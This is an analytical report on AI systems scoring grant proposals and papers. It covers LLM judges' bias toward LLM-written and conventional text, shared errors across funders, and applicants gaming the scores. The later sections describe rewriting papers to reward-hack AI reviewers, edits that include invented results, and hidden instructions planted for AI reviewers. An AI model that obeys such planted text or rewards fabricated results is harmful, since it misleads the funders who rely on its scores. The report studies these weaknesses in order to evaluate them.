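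Fluent writing about made-up research is the most serious test of an AI reviewer. For *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues had an AI system write papers about experiments that never took place. LLM reviewers often gave these papers scores high enough for acceptance, sometimes in the same review that raised doubts about their integrity. Proposals may be even harder to check, because the work has not happened yet and there are no results that could look suspicious.

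Comparisons with human readers show that LLM reviewers can also rank papers in the wrong order. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by LLMs than to those written by people. But when people read the 15 pairs of papers on the same topics with the largest gaps in score, they preferred the human-written paper in 57 per cent of cases and the LLM's in 33 per cent. These were the most extreme cases, so the LLM reviewers probably did better on the rest.

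It is hard to tell which of these weaknesses remain in newer models, because the experiments used different models and tasks. A stronger model should be better at detecting a missing method or an irrelevant reference. There is less reason to expect it to stop favoring confident prose, since that depends on what its training rewarded.

### Do LLMs prefer text written by LLMs?

If an LLM judge favors the way LLMs write, applicants who write their own proposals will be at a disadvantage. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and one by an LLM. Five LLMs chose which item to recommend, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the LLMs and a group of human assistants chose the item described by GPT-4.

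| Item | Chosen by LLMs | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Research papers, from abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Of the three types of item, abstracts are the most like grant proposals. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so part of the LLMs' preference may reflect better writing. Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which the LLMs' preference exceeds people's, which is 17 percentage points for abstracts. That figure is uncertain because only six people judged each type of item.

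Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reply to Yu et al* that the cause is a kind of halo effect, in which an LLM treats the familiar style as evidence that the item is better. This would be a mistake in a grant competition, since an LLM can describe a bad project in that style just as easily as a good one.

The preference was stronger for some LLMs' writing than for others'. LLMs chose products 89 per cent of the time when GPT-4 had described them, but only 66 per cent when the older GPT-3.5 had. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data and found no clear sign that models favoured their own text over other models' text. The average difference was 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the data make anything above about 4 points unlikely. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems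 describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the calculation uses public data. An applicant would apparently gain most from an LLM whose writing appeals to LLM judges in general, whether or not the funder used the same one, so choosing a judge from a different company would not solve the problem.

Newer studies have also weakened the evidence that models favour their own text. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study by Roytburg and colleagues in which only about half of the previously reported cases held up under a stricter test. In another, by Yang and colleagues, 20 LLMs judged pairs of equally good texts, and eight favoured their own text while nine marked it down. Much of this change comes from better tests rather than better models, and two 2025 studies found the strongest self-preference in a few of the most advanced models. These findings don't rule out that models prefer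 LLM prose in general, which would hurt applicants who write unaided.

People are swayed by style too, so this weakness counts against an AI allocator only if the AI is swayed more than the reviewers it would replace. On abstracts in 2025 it was, though perhaps not by much. A more important difference may be that people adjust. Employers on Freelancer.com began to discount tailored proposals on their own within months of ChatGPT's release. An LLM's preferences stay the same until a developer changes the model or the prompt. The NIH results suggest that grant reviewers may adjust more slowly than employers, perhaps because they rarely find out how a project turned out.

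### Does AI writing help level the field?

Even before AI, a proposal's polish depended not only on the project's merit but also on whether the applicant was writing in a first or second language and whether the university had a grants office. In the signalling example, a researcher with a strong project but poor English might have faced a cost of 12 and not applied. If AI cuts that cost to 2, the funder receives a good proposal it would otherwise have missed. The same tool can therefore bring in good projects while making it harder to tell them from weak ones.

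Researchers who work in a second language seem to use the tools more. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 21.36 million abstracts and found that recent changes in vocabulary and sentence structure were largest in texts by scholars in non-native English contexts. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopting LLMs was associated with a 43 to 89 per cent increase in output for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, depending on the preprint archive, and a 24 to 46 per cent increase for authors with "Caucasian" names in English-speaking countries. Writing more papers does not necessarily bring in more funding.

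Cowgill and colleagues' experiments come closer to measuring success, and they only partly support the idea that AI is a leveller. ChatGPT raised the ratings of pitches from English-speaking countries by about 7 per cent and those of pitches from other countries by about 2 per cent, although the difference was only borderline significant. It also helped evaluators recognise talent among writers from non-English-speaking countries, for whom the evaluators' typical squared error fell by about 16 per cent, but that error rose by about 19 per cent for writers from English-speaking countries.

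The likely explanation is that experts knew the English terms of their field and could steer ChatGPT, while non-experts with limited English could not. In the terms of the signalling example, the tool saved strong applicants much more effort than weak ones. That advantage may not have lasted, because current LLMs need less steering and work well in many more languages than ChatGPT did in 2023.

Better writing also helps little if it improves the parts that judges don't care about. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that LLMs improved cover letters, most of all for weaker applicants, but that this did not lead to more interviews, because the gains were mainly in standard passages with little influence on recruiters. LLM help may matter more if an AI allocator rewards polish throughout, but then applicants who can't afford the best tools, or prefer not to use them, would lose out. Laurito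 and colleagues call the price of access a "gate tax".

Punishing applicants for using AI would be a poor response. Barnett points out that detection is unreliable and that disqualifying people for AI text is unfair to those who use AI to improve their English. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analysed 69,209 health informatics articles and found that LLM help was not simply a marker of lower-quality work.

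Judges who stop trusting polish will have to rely on something else, and the alternatives may be less fair. Research on Research Institute's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding* recommends looking at researchers' track records, arguing that AI improves the worst proposals without improving the best ideas. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, warn that track records, preliminary data and established partnerships also reflect earlier funding. Their example is a researcher who wants to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers. Because the language has been poorly studied, the project has no dataset or partner and looks less feasible than a similar project in English, so the language remains poorly studied. They suggest small preparation grants for questions like this.

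### Scoring the claims instead of the prose

An AI allocator could avoid some of these problems by first rewriting every proposal as a list of claims in the same plain style, covering the question, method, sample, costs and evidence so far, and then scoring the list. Asking people to do this for 500 proposals would be expensive, but an LLM could do it in hours.

Related evidence suggests that this would help, but not enough. Żatuchin cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting two competing answers in the same style reduced LLM judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. Some of the remaining preference could have been justified, since the answers may have differed in content as well as style.

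AI writing tools also change what a proposal claims. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT shifted the topics people wrote about, so pitches for education start-ups mentioned specialised training less often. If an LLM invents a sensible-looking plan for recruiting patients, the plan will appear in the list of claims beside the parts the applicant thought through. Removing the polished wording does not show whether the applicant understands the plan, but an interview might.

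The LLM that writes the list can introduce its own errors. It may fill in a missing step without flagging it, just as LLM reviewers tend to overlook unclear writing. It may also keep a proposal's broad promises and drop its technical detail, which would penalise the narrow, specific style that lowered women's scores at the Gates Foundation.

A funder could check for both problems by making two altered copies of each of 100 old proposals. An LLM would polish the prose of one copy without changing the plan, and a researcher would delete an essential step of the method from the other. If the conversion works, the polished copy should score the same as the original and the damaged copy lower. If all three score the same, the conversion has removed the evidence along with the style.

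## Pressure towards conventional ideas and identical verdicts

A clearly written proposal can still lose because its idea is unfamiliar. Researchers have long complained that grant review favours safe projects. An AI allocator could favour them even more than the people it replaces, and applicants would find this harder to avoid if many funders used the same system.

### How reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

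Boudreau and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied a medical school's competition for research ideas on endocrine disease. They randomly assigned 150 short, anonymous proposals to 142 medical researchers, who scored each one's likely impact from 1 to 10. A librarian tagged the proposals with standard medical keywords, and the team measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of life-science papers.

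The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for topic and the applicant's publication record. Most of the drop was among the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, slightly more novel ones scored higher. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, so the most unusual proposals may have been weaker. For example, a proposal might combine keywords that had never appeared together because no sensible project needs both.

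Sharing scores can add to reviewers' caution. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran experiments in two medical grant competitions. Reviewers scored a proposal, then saw made-up scores attributed to other experts and could change their own. Those who saw lower scores cut theirs by about 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by about 0.45. If two reviewers disagree and each sees the other's score, their average would fall by about 0.15 points. The gap was narrower among reviewers whose first score was in the middle of the scale (a cut of 0.63 compared with an increase of 0.56 in the simplest analysis).

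The experiments suggest that sharing scores favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with great strengths and some flaws, though they did not measure novelty. The same might happen if a funder shows reviewers an AI's scores before they settle their own, and harsh AI scores might sway reviewers more than generous ones.

Records from large funders also mostly suggest that riskier or more novel research is less likely to be funded. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined more than 100,000 cycles of NIH grants and found that riskier projects were renewed at markedly lower rates, especially those of new investigators. The European Research Council (ERC) was set up to back high-risk research, but *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* found that applicants with a history of highly novel work were less likely to win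 its grants, even among those with excellent publications. Researchers who studied Sinergia, a Swiss scheme for groundbreaking collaborations, report a similar penalty in Research Professional News.

Other studies find no penalty for novelty. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) found no clear link between a proposal's novelty and its chance of funding at Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation. *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), by Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, even found that 49 journals were more likely to accept manuscripts that cited unusual combinations of journals. The data covered about 27,000 manuscripts, according to the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022). But journals judge finished work, and an unusual method that has already produced results is much less risky than one that exists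 only in a plan.

Overwork may be one reason panels favour conventional proposals. Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim* reports that ERC panels had so many proposals that they took short cuts. *Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017), a study of research projects at a professional services firm, argues that a heavy workload makes panels less receptive to novelty. AI could therefore help unusual proposals if it took over routine checks and gave panels more time to read.

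### Why an AI judge could be more cautious

If a classifier learns reviewers' dislike of unusual proposals, its training data will also include few unusual winners, and so little evidence that such projects can be good. The one winner that la Caixa's triage would have rejected in 2022 looked unlike the programme's usual winners.

An LLM may favor familiar ideas even if it was never trained on funding decisions. It learns by predicting the next word in existing text, so common combinations of ideas are more predictable to it than rare ones. A proposal's predictability may be linked to the score the LLM gives it, although the score is not a measure of predictability. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that LLM judges rated more predictable text higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written it.

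Averaging scores over several runs can hide the occasional high scores a model gives an odd idea. Suppose an LLM gives one proposal a 6 in three of ten runs and a 3 in the other seven, and gives another a 4 every time. The first averages 3.9 and ranks below the second. Its high scores may be noise, but a funder looking for a few large successes might want a person to read it.

There are also reasons to expect an AI to be more open-minded than a person. It has no school of thought to defend, and it can compare an idea with far more papers than any reviewer has read. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which scientists were more willing to adopt AI-generated ideas that resembled their own work. Whether they thought an idea was true also mattered more than twice as much as its novelty.

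### Can LLMs recognise a new idea?

An AI has to recognise novelty to reward it. Bao and colleagues had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that LLMs had generated from the scientists' own papers, then had other LLMs rate the same ideas. No LLM's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility or likelihood of being true. The LLMs rated nearly every idea in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

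Tests on machine-learning ideas show the same pattern. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that no LLM correctly identified any idea in the lowest novelty category. If an allocator gives almost every proposal some credit for novelty, increasing the weight on novelty will barely change the ranking.

Newer models can do better, but their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on submissions to a machine-learning conference. They chose clear cases, in which reviewers agreed about a paper's originality and its scores were near the top or bottom of its field. At telling novel ideas from unoriginal ones, the best model scored 81 out of 100 and the worst scored 61, where guessing would score around 50.

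The researchers then removed the instructions' warning against giving credit for trivial advances, which raised one model's score by 10 points and lowered the best model's by 7. In another test, the models had to choose the more novel of two ideas. Telling them that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, without saying which was which, could change a model's verdict on more than half of the pairs. Giving the models related papers or more time to reason helped little.

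LLM judges may also overrate the novelty of ideas that LLMs produce. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports that LLM judges strongly preferred research questions written by LLMs to questions taken from real papers, while experts preferred the questions from the papers. Sternlicht and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs, each with one human idea and one LLM idea, without knowing the sources. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs, while the best model had preferred the LLM's idea or failed to choose in 25 of them.

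### AI-written proposals look more like past winners

Applicants who use AI may narrow the range of ideas before any judge sees them. The largest study of this, by Qian and colleagues, used 5,700 confidential proposals from two American universities, including rejected ones, and 131,000 public awards, all from 2021 to 2025. Of the confidential proposals, about 1,600 went to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

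The researchers estimated how much of each abstract an LLM had written or revised. They took thousands of abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and expand it again. This showed which words became more or less common when an LLM rewrote a text. They then treated each later abstract as a mixture:

word pattern = (1 − α) × human pattern + α × LLM pattern

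Here α is the share of sentences in an abstract that an LLM has modified, estimated as the value that best fits the abstract's words. Estimated AI use rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and the other with an α of around 10 to 15 per cent.

To measure distinctiveness, the researchers used a model that turns each scientific text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. They calculated each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked the abstracts from 0 to 100. The table compares abstracts with high AI use (the 75th percentile) and low AI use (the 25th).

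| Difference with high AI use | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | About 5 points lower | About 4 points lower |
| Chance of funding | No clear difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers in the first year or two | No clear difference | About 5% more |
| Highly cited papers | No clear difference | No clear difference |

AI use was also linked to less distinctive confidential proposals at both agencies. All the comparisons are between projects by the same investigator and adjust for field, year and grant size.

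The lower distinctiveness does not seem to come from writing style alone. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the 2021 abstracts without altering their content, their average distinctiveness barely changed. Investigators who used more AI did not move further from their own earlier proposals, but they did move closer to what the agency had recently funded.

All of these results are correlations. An investigator might use AI more for a routine follow-up study than for an ambitious new project, in which case the choice of project would explain the lower distinctiveness. The link with distinctiveness also stopped being statistically significant when the researchers used a Gemini model instead of GPT-3.5 to learn the LLM pattern, perhaps because few applicants were using Gemini at the time. The Times Higher Education headline *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) therefore goes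 further than the evidence.

The difference between the agencies is also unexplained, and it remained when the researchers looked only at biomedical and clinical research. They suggest that NIH reviewers may prefer incremental projects that are sure to produce papers, but did not test this.

A shift of four or five places in 100 is modest, but it could grow if funders trained AI judges on recent winners, because applicants' and funders' tools would both draw on the same past successes. Dashun Wang, one of the researchers, asks in Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) whether AI that learns from earlier successful proposals will make future research less adventurous.

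### When every funder uses the same judge

A researcher whose proposal one panel dislikes can send it to another funder. The second application helps much less if both funders use the same AI. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, which researchers call monoculture, their errors coincide.

Suppose ten funders each reject 80 per cent of the proposals they receive. If their decisions were unrelated, the chance that all ten would reject a given proposal would be 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. If all ten used the same AI in the same way, it would be 80 per cent.

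Real panels fall in between, because they all respond to merit. If ten separate panels each had three reviewers with the reliability found at UKRI, and scores followed a bell curve, about 38 per cent of proposals would fail at all ten, and most of those would be weak. The next table shows what would happen to the best fifth of proposals if each went to all ten funders.

| How the ten funders judge | Share of the best fifth rejected by all ten |
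|---|---|
| Ten separate panels of three reviewers | Under 1% |
| One shared AI as accurate as a panel of three | 44% |
| One shared AI as accurate as Gemma 3 27B in the UKRI study | 63% |

With only three funders, the figure for separate panels rises to about 11 per cent, while the other two stay the same. These figures make human panels look better than they are, because the noise model counts reviewers' shared prejudices as merit. If reviewers everywhere mark down very novel work, submitting it to ten panels will not help. Even so, a good proposal gets several real chances with separate panels and only one with a shared AI.

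Sharing an AI can leave everyone worse off, even if it is more accurate than the funders' own panels. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in a model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Two firms hire from the same group of candidates, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that both firms share.

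The same thing can happen with grants. Suppose there are three projects worth 2, 1 and 0, and two funders that can each fund one. Each funder's panel ranks the best project first 57 per cent of the time, and the AI does so 59 per cent of the time. (These figures come from the Mallows model, which multiplies a ranking's relative probability by a fixed factor for each pair of projects in the wrong order, here 0.5 for the panels and 0.465 for the AI.) With separate panels, the two funders choose projects worth an average of 2.48 in total. If both use the AI, the average total falls to 2.47.

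The total falls because a second panel judges the remaining projects afresh and sometimes corrects the first panel's mistakes, while a second funder using the same AI takes the next project on the same list. But neither funder gains by returning to its own panel, because it would lose more when choosing first than it would gain when choosing second.

The loss in this example is under 1 per cent, and it disappears if the AI ranks the best project first 61 per cent of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result therefore counts against funders sharing an AI that is only slightly better than their panels, but not one that is much better.

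Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision by one organisation does not usually wrong the person it affects, who can try elsewhere. But if every organisation uses the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, one arbitrary feature can exclude a person from a whole field. They think this wrongs the person because it shuts them out of so many opportunities without a good enough reason.

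Funding a project on its eleventh attempt wastes money if the model was right to reject it the first ten times. But at the accuracy LLMs showed on the UKRI proposals, one rejection is weak evidence that a project is bad, and nine more by the same model add nothing to that evidence.

### Would different models help?

Even if each funder chose a different model, the models would often make the same mistakes. In the Swedish study, the models' scores correlated more with each other (0.34) than with the human scores (0.22). If merit were the only reason the models agreed, the correlation between their scores would have been only about 0.08, or 0.15 on cautious assumptions about how reliable the human scores were. The rest of their agreement must come from shared preferences, or from merit that the experts missed.

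Tests outside grant review also suggest that models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using models from several companies therefore helps somewhat, but adding a human reviewer probably brings in a more independent opinion.

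Different prompts would also produce different verdicts, as Sternlicht and colleagues' results show. But a proposal would then win or lose because of the prompt's wording, which has nothing to do with the proposal's merit. If funders want chance to play a part, they can openly draw lots among proposals of similar quality.

### Setting money aside for disputed proposals

Some people suggest reserving part of the budget for proposals that divide reviewers. *Choose Your Moments*, a working paper on peer review and risk, argues that novel ideas are less likely to get high ratings from everyone, so a funder that ranks proposals by average score will tend to miss them.

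There is little evidence that disagreement among reviewers identifies novel work. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers' scores varied no more for novel proposals than for others. Jared Wadley reports for the University of Michigan that reviewers at the 49 journals did not disagree more about novel manuscripts either. Disagreement also did not predict citations in the study of grants reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, although that study included few truly divisive proposals.

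Disagreement between runs of the same LLM is even less promising, because it may only mean that the proposal falls between two scores. A funder could learn more from cases where people and the AI disagree. If it reserved five of every 100 grants for proposals that human reviewers ranked high and the AI ranked low, it could later see whether the reviewers or the AI had been right.

Funders can also reserve money for neglected topics. Trattner and LaRosa point out that a series of defensible decisions on individual applications can still leave an important area unable to compete. An AI that scores proposals one at a time will not detect this, but a funder can by reviewing everything it has funded over several years.

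### Asking for novelty, or training for it

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to value novelty. This has had mixed success with people, since the ERC's panels passed over applicants with novel records despite its mission. With LLMs, the results depend on the exact instruction. An LLM asked for novelty in general may reward ideas that only sound new. In the study of research questions, LLMs came closer to the experts' view when they judged how narrow a question was. A funder would need to test each instruction on old proposals that experts had rated for novelty.

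Training has produced better results. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's internal activity during reasoning and uses it to guide the final answer. The method improved novelty judgements by 22 per cent over strong alternatives and reduced the tendency to rate everything as moderately novel. It requires access to a model's inner workings, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial LLMs.

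Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small open model on their scientists' ratings. Given two biology ideas, it picked the one the scientist had rated more novel 69 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for an OpenAI research agent that could search the literature. On a different task, choosing the better of two papers, human conference reviewers agreed with each other 61 per cent of the time.

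The trained model predicts an idea's novelty separately from its feasibility and its chance of being true. A funder with such scores could decide how much novelty should count, instead of adopting the weight past panels gave it.

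## How applicants adapt to an AI judge

If a funder tells its AI allocator to reward novelty, more applicants will probably describe their projects as novel. Nearly all the tests of AI scoring so far have used proposals that people wrote for human reviewers. Once an AI's score helps decide who gets funded, applicants have a reason to write for the AI instead, and the model may do worse on their proposals than it did in tests.

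### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. The paper *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. The Contestant sees the rule and can then change, at a cost, whatever the Jury looks at. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a Contestant facing rejection will make a change that gets them accepted if it costs less than 2. The Jury tries to judge applicants as they were before they changed anything.

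Children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school. If a school used the number of books to choose pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads, and the number would stop predicting how well their children do.

The Jury can sometimes correct for this by raising the funding line. Suppose a funder wants every project that deserves at least 6 out of 10, and any applicant can add up to 2 points by gaming the system before the effort outweighs the grant. If the line is at 6, projects that deserve only a 4 can get in. If the funder moves it to 8, only projects that deserve at least a 6 can reach it, so the right projects are funded again. However, applicants who deserve a 6 or 7 now have to game the system to get grants they could otherwise have won honestly.

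This correction fails if some applicants can game more easily than others. If the line is at 8, someone who deserves a 5 but has better tools may add 3 points and win, while someone who deserves a 7 and adds nothing misses out. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when the money or effort needed to change has a simple structure, as with buying books. They also proved that, in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to locally best rules, which no small change would improve.

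A funder doesn't need the best possible rule, though. Hardt and colleagues' method accounts for which features spammers would find hard to change, such as a link to malware, which is often the point of the message. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimates of this difficulty were wrong. In a grant proposal, pilot data or a signed agreement with a hospital might be similarly hard to change.

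Keeping the rule secret is a weaker defence, because details leak and outsiders can work out much of the rule from past decisions. A public funder also has to tell applicants what it is looking for.

### Better projects and better scores

In this model every change counts as gaming, but a funder would welcome changes that improve the project itself. Suppose an AI reviewer marks down two clinical trials because 40 patients are too few to detect the expected effect. One applicant brings in two more hospitals and raises the number to 120. The other keeps the 40 patients and adds a paragraph on the advantages of small, closely studied groups. Both scores may rise, even though the second trial is still too small to detect the effect.

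AI feedback can lead to real improvements. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an AI system revise 30 machine-learning papers, most of which a conference had rejected. The system could edit the text and run new experiments. Guided by reviews, it resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the researchers had carried out the work, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying ideas. A second AI reviewer, which had no part in the revisions, also gave the later versions higher scores.

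Grant applicants can respond to the same criticisms with much less effort, because they only have to promise a missing experiment, whereas the AI system had to run it. An allocator that gives credit for a larger sample should therefore check that the budget and timetable allow for it, but current LLM reviewers often miss feasibility problems of this kind.

### Rehearsing against the judge

Applicants who can run the funder's model, or a similar one, can score as many drafts as they like before submitting. Suppose an LLM's score for a project varies with the wording of the proposal, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. An applicant who generates 50 drafts and submits the highest-scoring one can expect to gain about 0.22 points. That is about three-quarters of the standard deviation across all the proposals in one UKRI engineering competition, which was 0.29 points for the best LLM's average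 scores. If nobody else did this and scores followed a bell curve, an average applicant's chance in a competition that funds one in five would rise from 20 to about 47 per cent. Generating 1,000 drafts would raise the gain only to 0.32 points.

The 0.1 is a guess, but a funder could measure the real figure by having an LLM reword old proposals and scoring each version. Only score differences caused by the wording count, because a draft that scored well through random variation between runs will lose its advantage when the funder scores it again. Averaging several runs doesn't protect the funder, because applicants can also average runs to find which draft scores highest on average.

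The experiments so far have used research papers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite papers once, using an AI review of each. This raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. The two AI reviewers' average scores were 7.3 and 6.1, and human reviewers' was 4.3. In *LLM-REVal*, 35 rejected papers by human authors gained 0.36 points after an LLM revised them in response to AI reviews. Some of that gain probably didn't come from the revisions, because papers rejected on an unluckily low score tend to score higher the second time even if nobody changes them.

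To check for this, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026, *Review Arcade*) had one model review and edit 984 papers over ten rounds, and also rescore the unedited papers.

| Treatment | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| No edits, scored again | 27% | 28% |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 22% |
| Any edits, including invented results | 36% | 28% |

After superficial edits, 36 per cent of scores rose, but 27 per cent rose without any edits, so the first figure overstates the effect of gaming. Superficial edits worked better on papers that the conference had rejected, where 42 per cent of scores rose and 19 per cent fell. Allowing the model to invent results didn't help further, perhaps because it rarely did so or because the additions contradicted the rest of the paper.

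Hatzel and colleagues also tested Baumann and colleagues' instructions after removing the parts that might invite deeper changes, and found no clear effect. Some of the 0.45 points may therefore have come from changes in substance.

The choice of writing tool matters too. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), rewrites by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.29 points, while rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 raised them by only 0.02. Under a stricter evaluation procedure, the gain from Opus 4.8 increased to 0.46 points. Most of the gains came within two rounds of rewriting. Even modest gains like these can decide who wins near the funding line.

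Some researchers have gone further and hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid, according to Baumann and colleagues.

### Would the gains survive a different judge?

A funder could use a model that applicants don't have, but this would give only partial protection. In Baumann and colleagues' study, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at 0.15 with human scores. Models also agreed with each other more than with people on the Swedish proposals in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* If two models' preferences between drafts of the same proposal also correlate at 0.49, the applicant with 50 drafts would keep about half of the gain and have about a 32 per cent chance of winning instead of 47 per cent.

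The low correlation with human scores suggests that less of the gain would carry over to human reviewers. None of these experiments had people score both the original and edited versions to check this.

A funder could test how much applicants gain by tailoring proposals to an AI judge. It could take 200 old proposals, have an LLM rewrite each one to please the AI, and give each human reviewer either the original or the rewrite at random. If the AI's scores rose and the reviewers' scores did not, the increase would show roughly how many points tailoring adds, and the funder would have a good reason to keep people among the judges.

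### More applications and fewer awards

AI also makes it easier to apply more often. The Research on Research Institute found that applications to 12 funders in six countries rose by 17 per cent from 2022 to 2024, and by 57 per cent from 2022 to 2025. The increase by 2025 ranged from 14 per cent for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142 per cent for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led the work, believe AI played a significant part, but wrote that it was "not yet possible to pinpoint" its effect, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026).

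The rise in applications has other plausible causes. Naddaf (2025), in *Is academic research becoming too competitive?*, reports that budget cuts and political instability were leading researchers in the United States to look for jobs in Europe, and that universities were under growing financial pressure. The Research Council of Norway had seen no major change in applications, although Norwegian researchers can use the same AI tools. Applications also surged long before LLMs. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* describes a 40 per cent rise in proposals to the US National Science Foundation after 2001, while success rates fell from 27 per cent in 2002 to 20–22 per cent between 2004 and 2008.

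The Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships had 10,360 applications in 2024 and about 17,000 in 2025, and their success rate fell from 16.4 to 9.6 per cent. Science|Business' *"Coin toss" competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded* reports that the European Commission attributes the rise to more applicants based outside the EU. But in Naddaf's figures, only 1,238 applications came from countries that are neither in the EU nor associated with its research programme. Even if all of those were new, they would explain less than a fifth of the increase. Some of the other applicants may have lived outside the EU and applied through a European university.

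The scores are better evidence that AI was involved. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that the share of these proposals falling below the quality threshold dropped from about 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. An influx of applicants would not normally lower that share. Better writing tools could, but so would more generous reviewers.

In Britain, budgets explain much of the recent fall in success rates. UKRI (2025) reported that its award rate fell from 36 per cent in 2017-18 to 19 per cent in 2024-25. The number of applications it assessed doubled over that period, while the number of awards rose by 3 per cent. But the comparison starts five years before ChatGPT, and more than half of the 2024-25 applications went to Innovate UK, which mostly funds businesses. Times Higher Education's *UK research council success rates fall as budgets tighten* (2023) reported that the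 success rate for open calls at the research councils that fund universities was still 26 per cent in 2022-23.

The award rate fell from 27 per cent in 2023-24 to 19 per cent in 2025-26, according to newer figures in UKRI's *Statistical Publication*, which use revised definitions. Over those two years, applications assessed fell by 32 per cent, but awards fell by 53 per cent, from 7,606 to 3,567, as UKRI committed less money in advance and paused some calls. If UKRI had made as many awards in 2025-26 as in 2023-24, the award rate would have been 40 per cent.

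AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the number of researchers who won the main type of project grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fell from 7,720 to 5,885 in a year. More people applied, but the government had also told NIH to pay for multi-year grants up front, which left less money for new ones.

### How competition uses up the value of grants

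A low success rate is a problem even if the right projects win, because the losers also spent time on their proposals. An older survey that Gross and Bergstrom cite found that staff at leading American universities spent 19 per cent of their research time preparing proposals.

In their contest model, this effort can use up much of what the grants are worth. Each researcher weighs the value of winning against the research they could have done in the time it takes to write the proposal. Writing sharpens their ideas, which makes up for a third of that lost research, and the rest is wasted.

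The simplest case is a panel that judges the strength of proposals perfectly. The winners then all write proposals of the same strength, just high enough that researchers with worse projects don't find it worth competing. Call the value of the project at the funding line *v*\*. Its author gains nothing overall, because the unrecovered cost of the proposal equals *v*\*, the whole value of the project. In Gross and Bergstrom's main example, the work is inversely proportional to the project's value, so

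waste for a winner with a project worth *v* = (*v*\*)² / *v*

The table applies this to their example, in which projects are worth between 0.25 and 1 and good ones are rarer than poor ones. The last column adds a private reward of 0.25 for winning, such as prestige or promotion.

| Share of projects funded | Average value of a funded project | Average waste per grant | Waste with prestige added |
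|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
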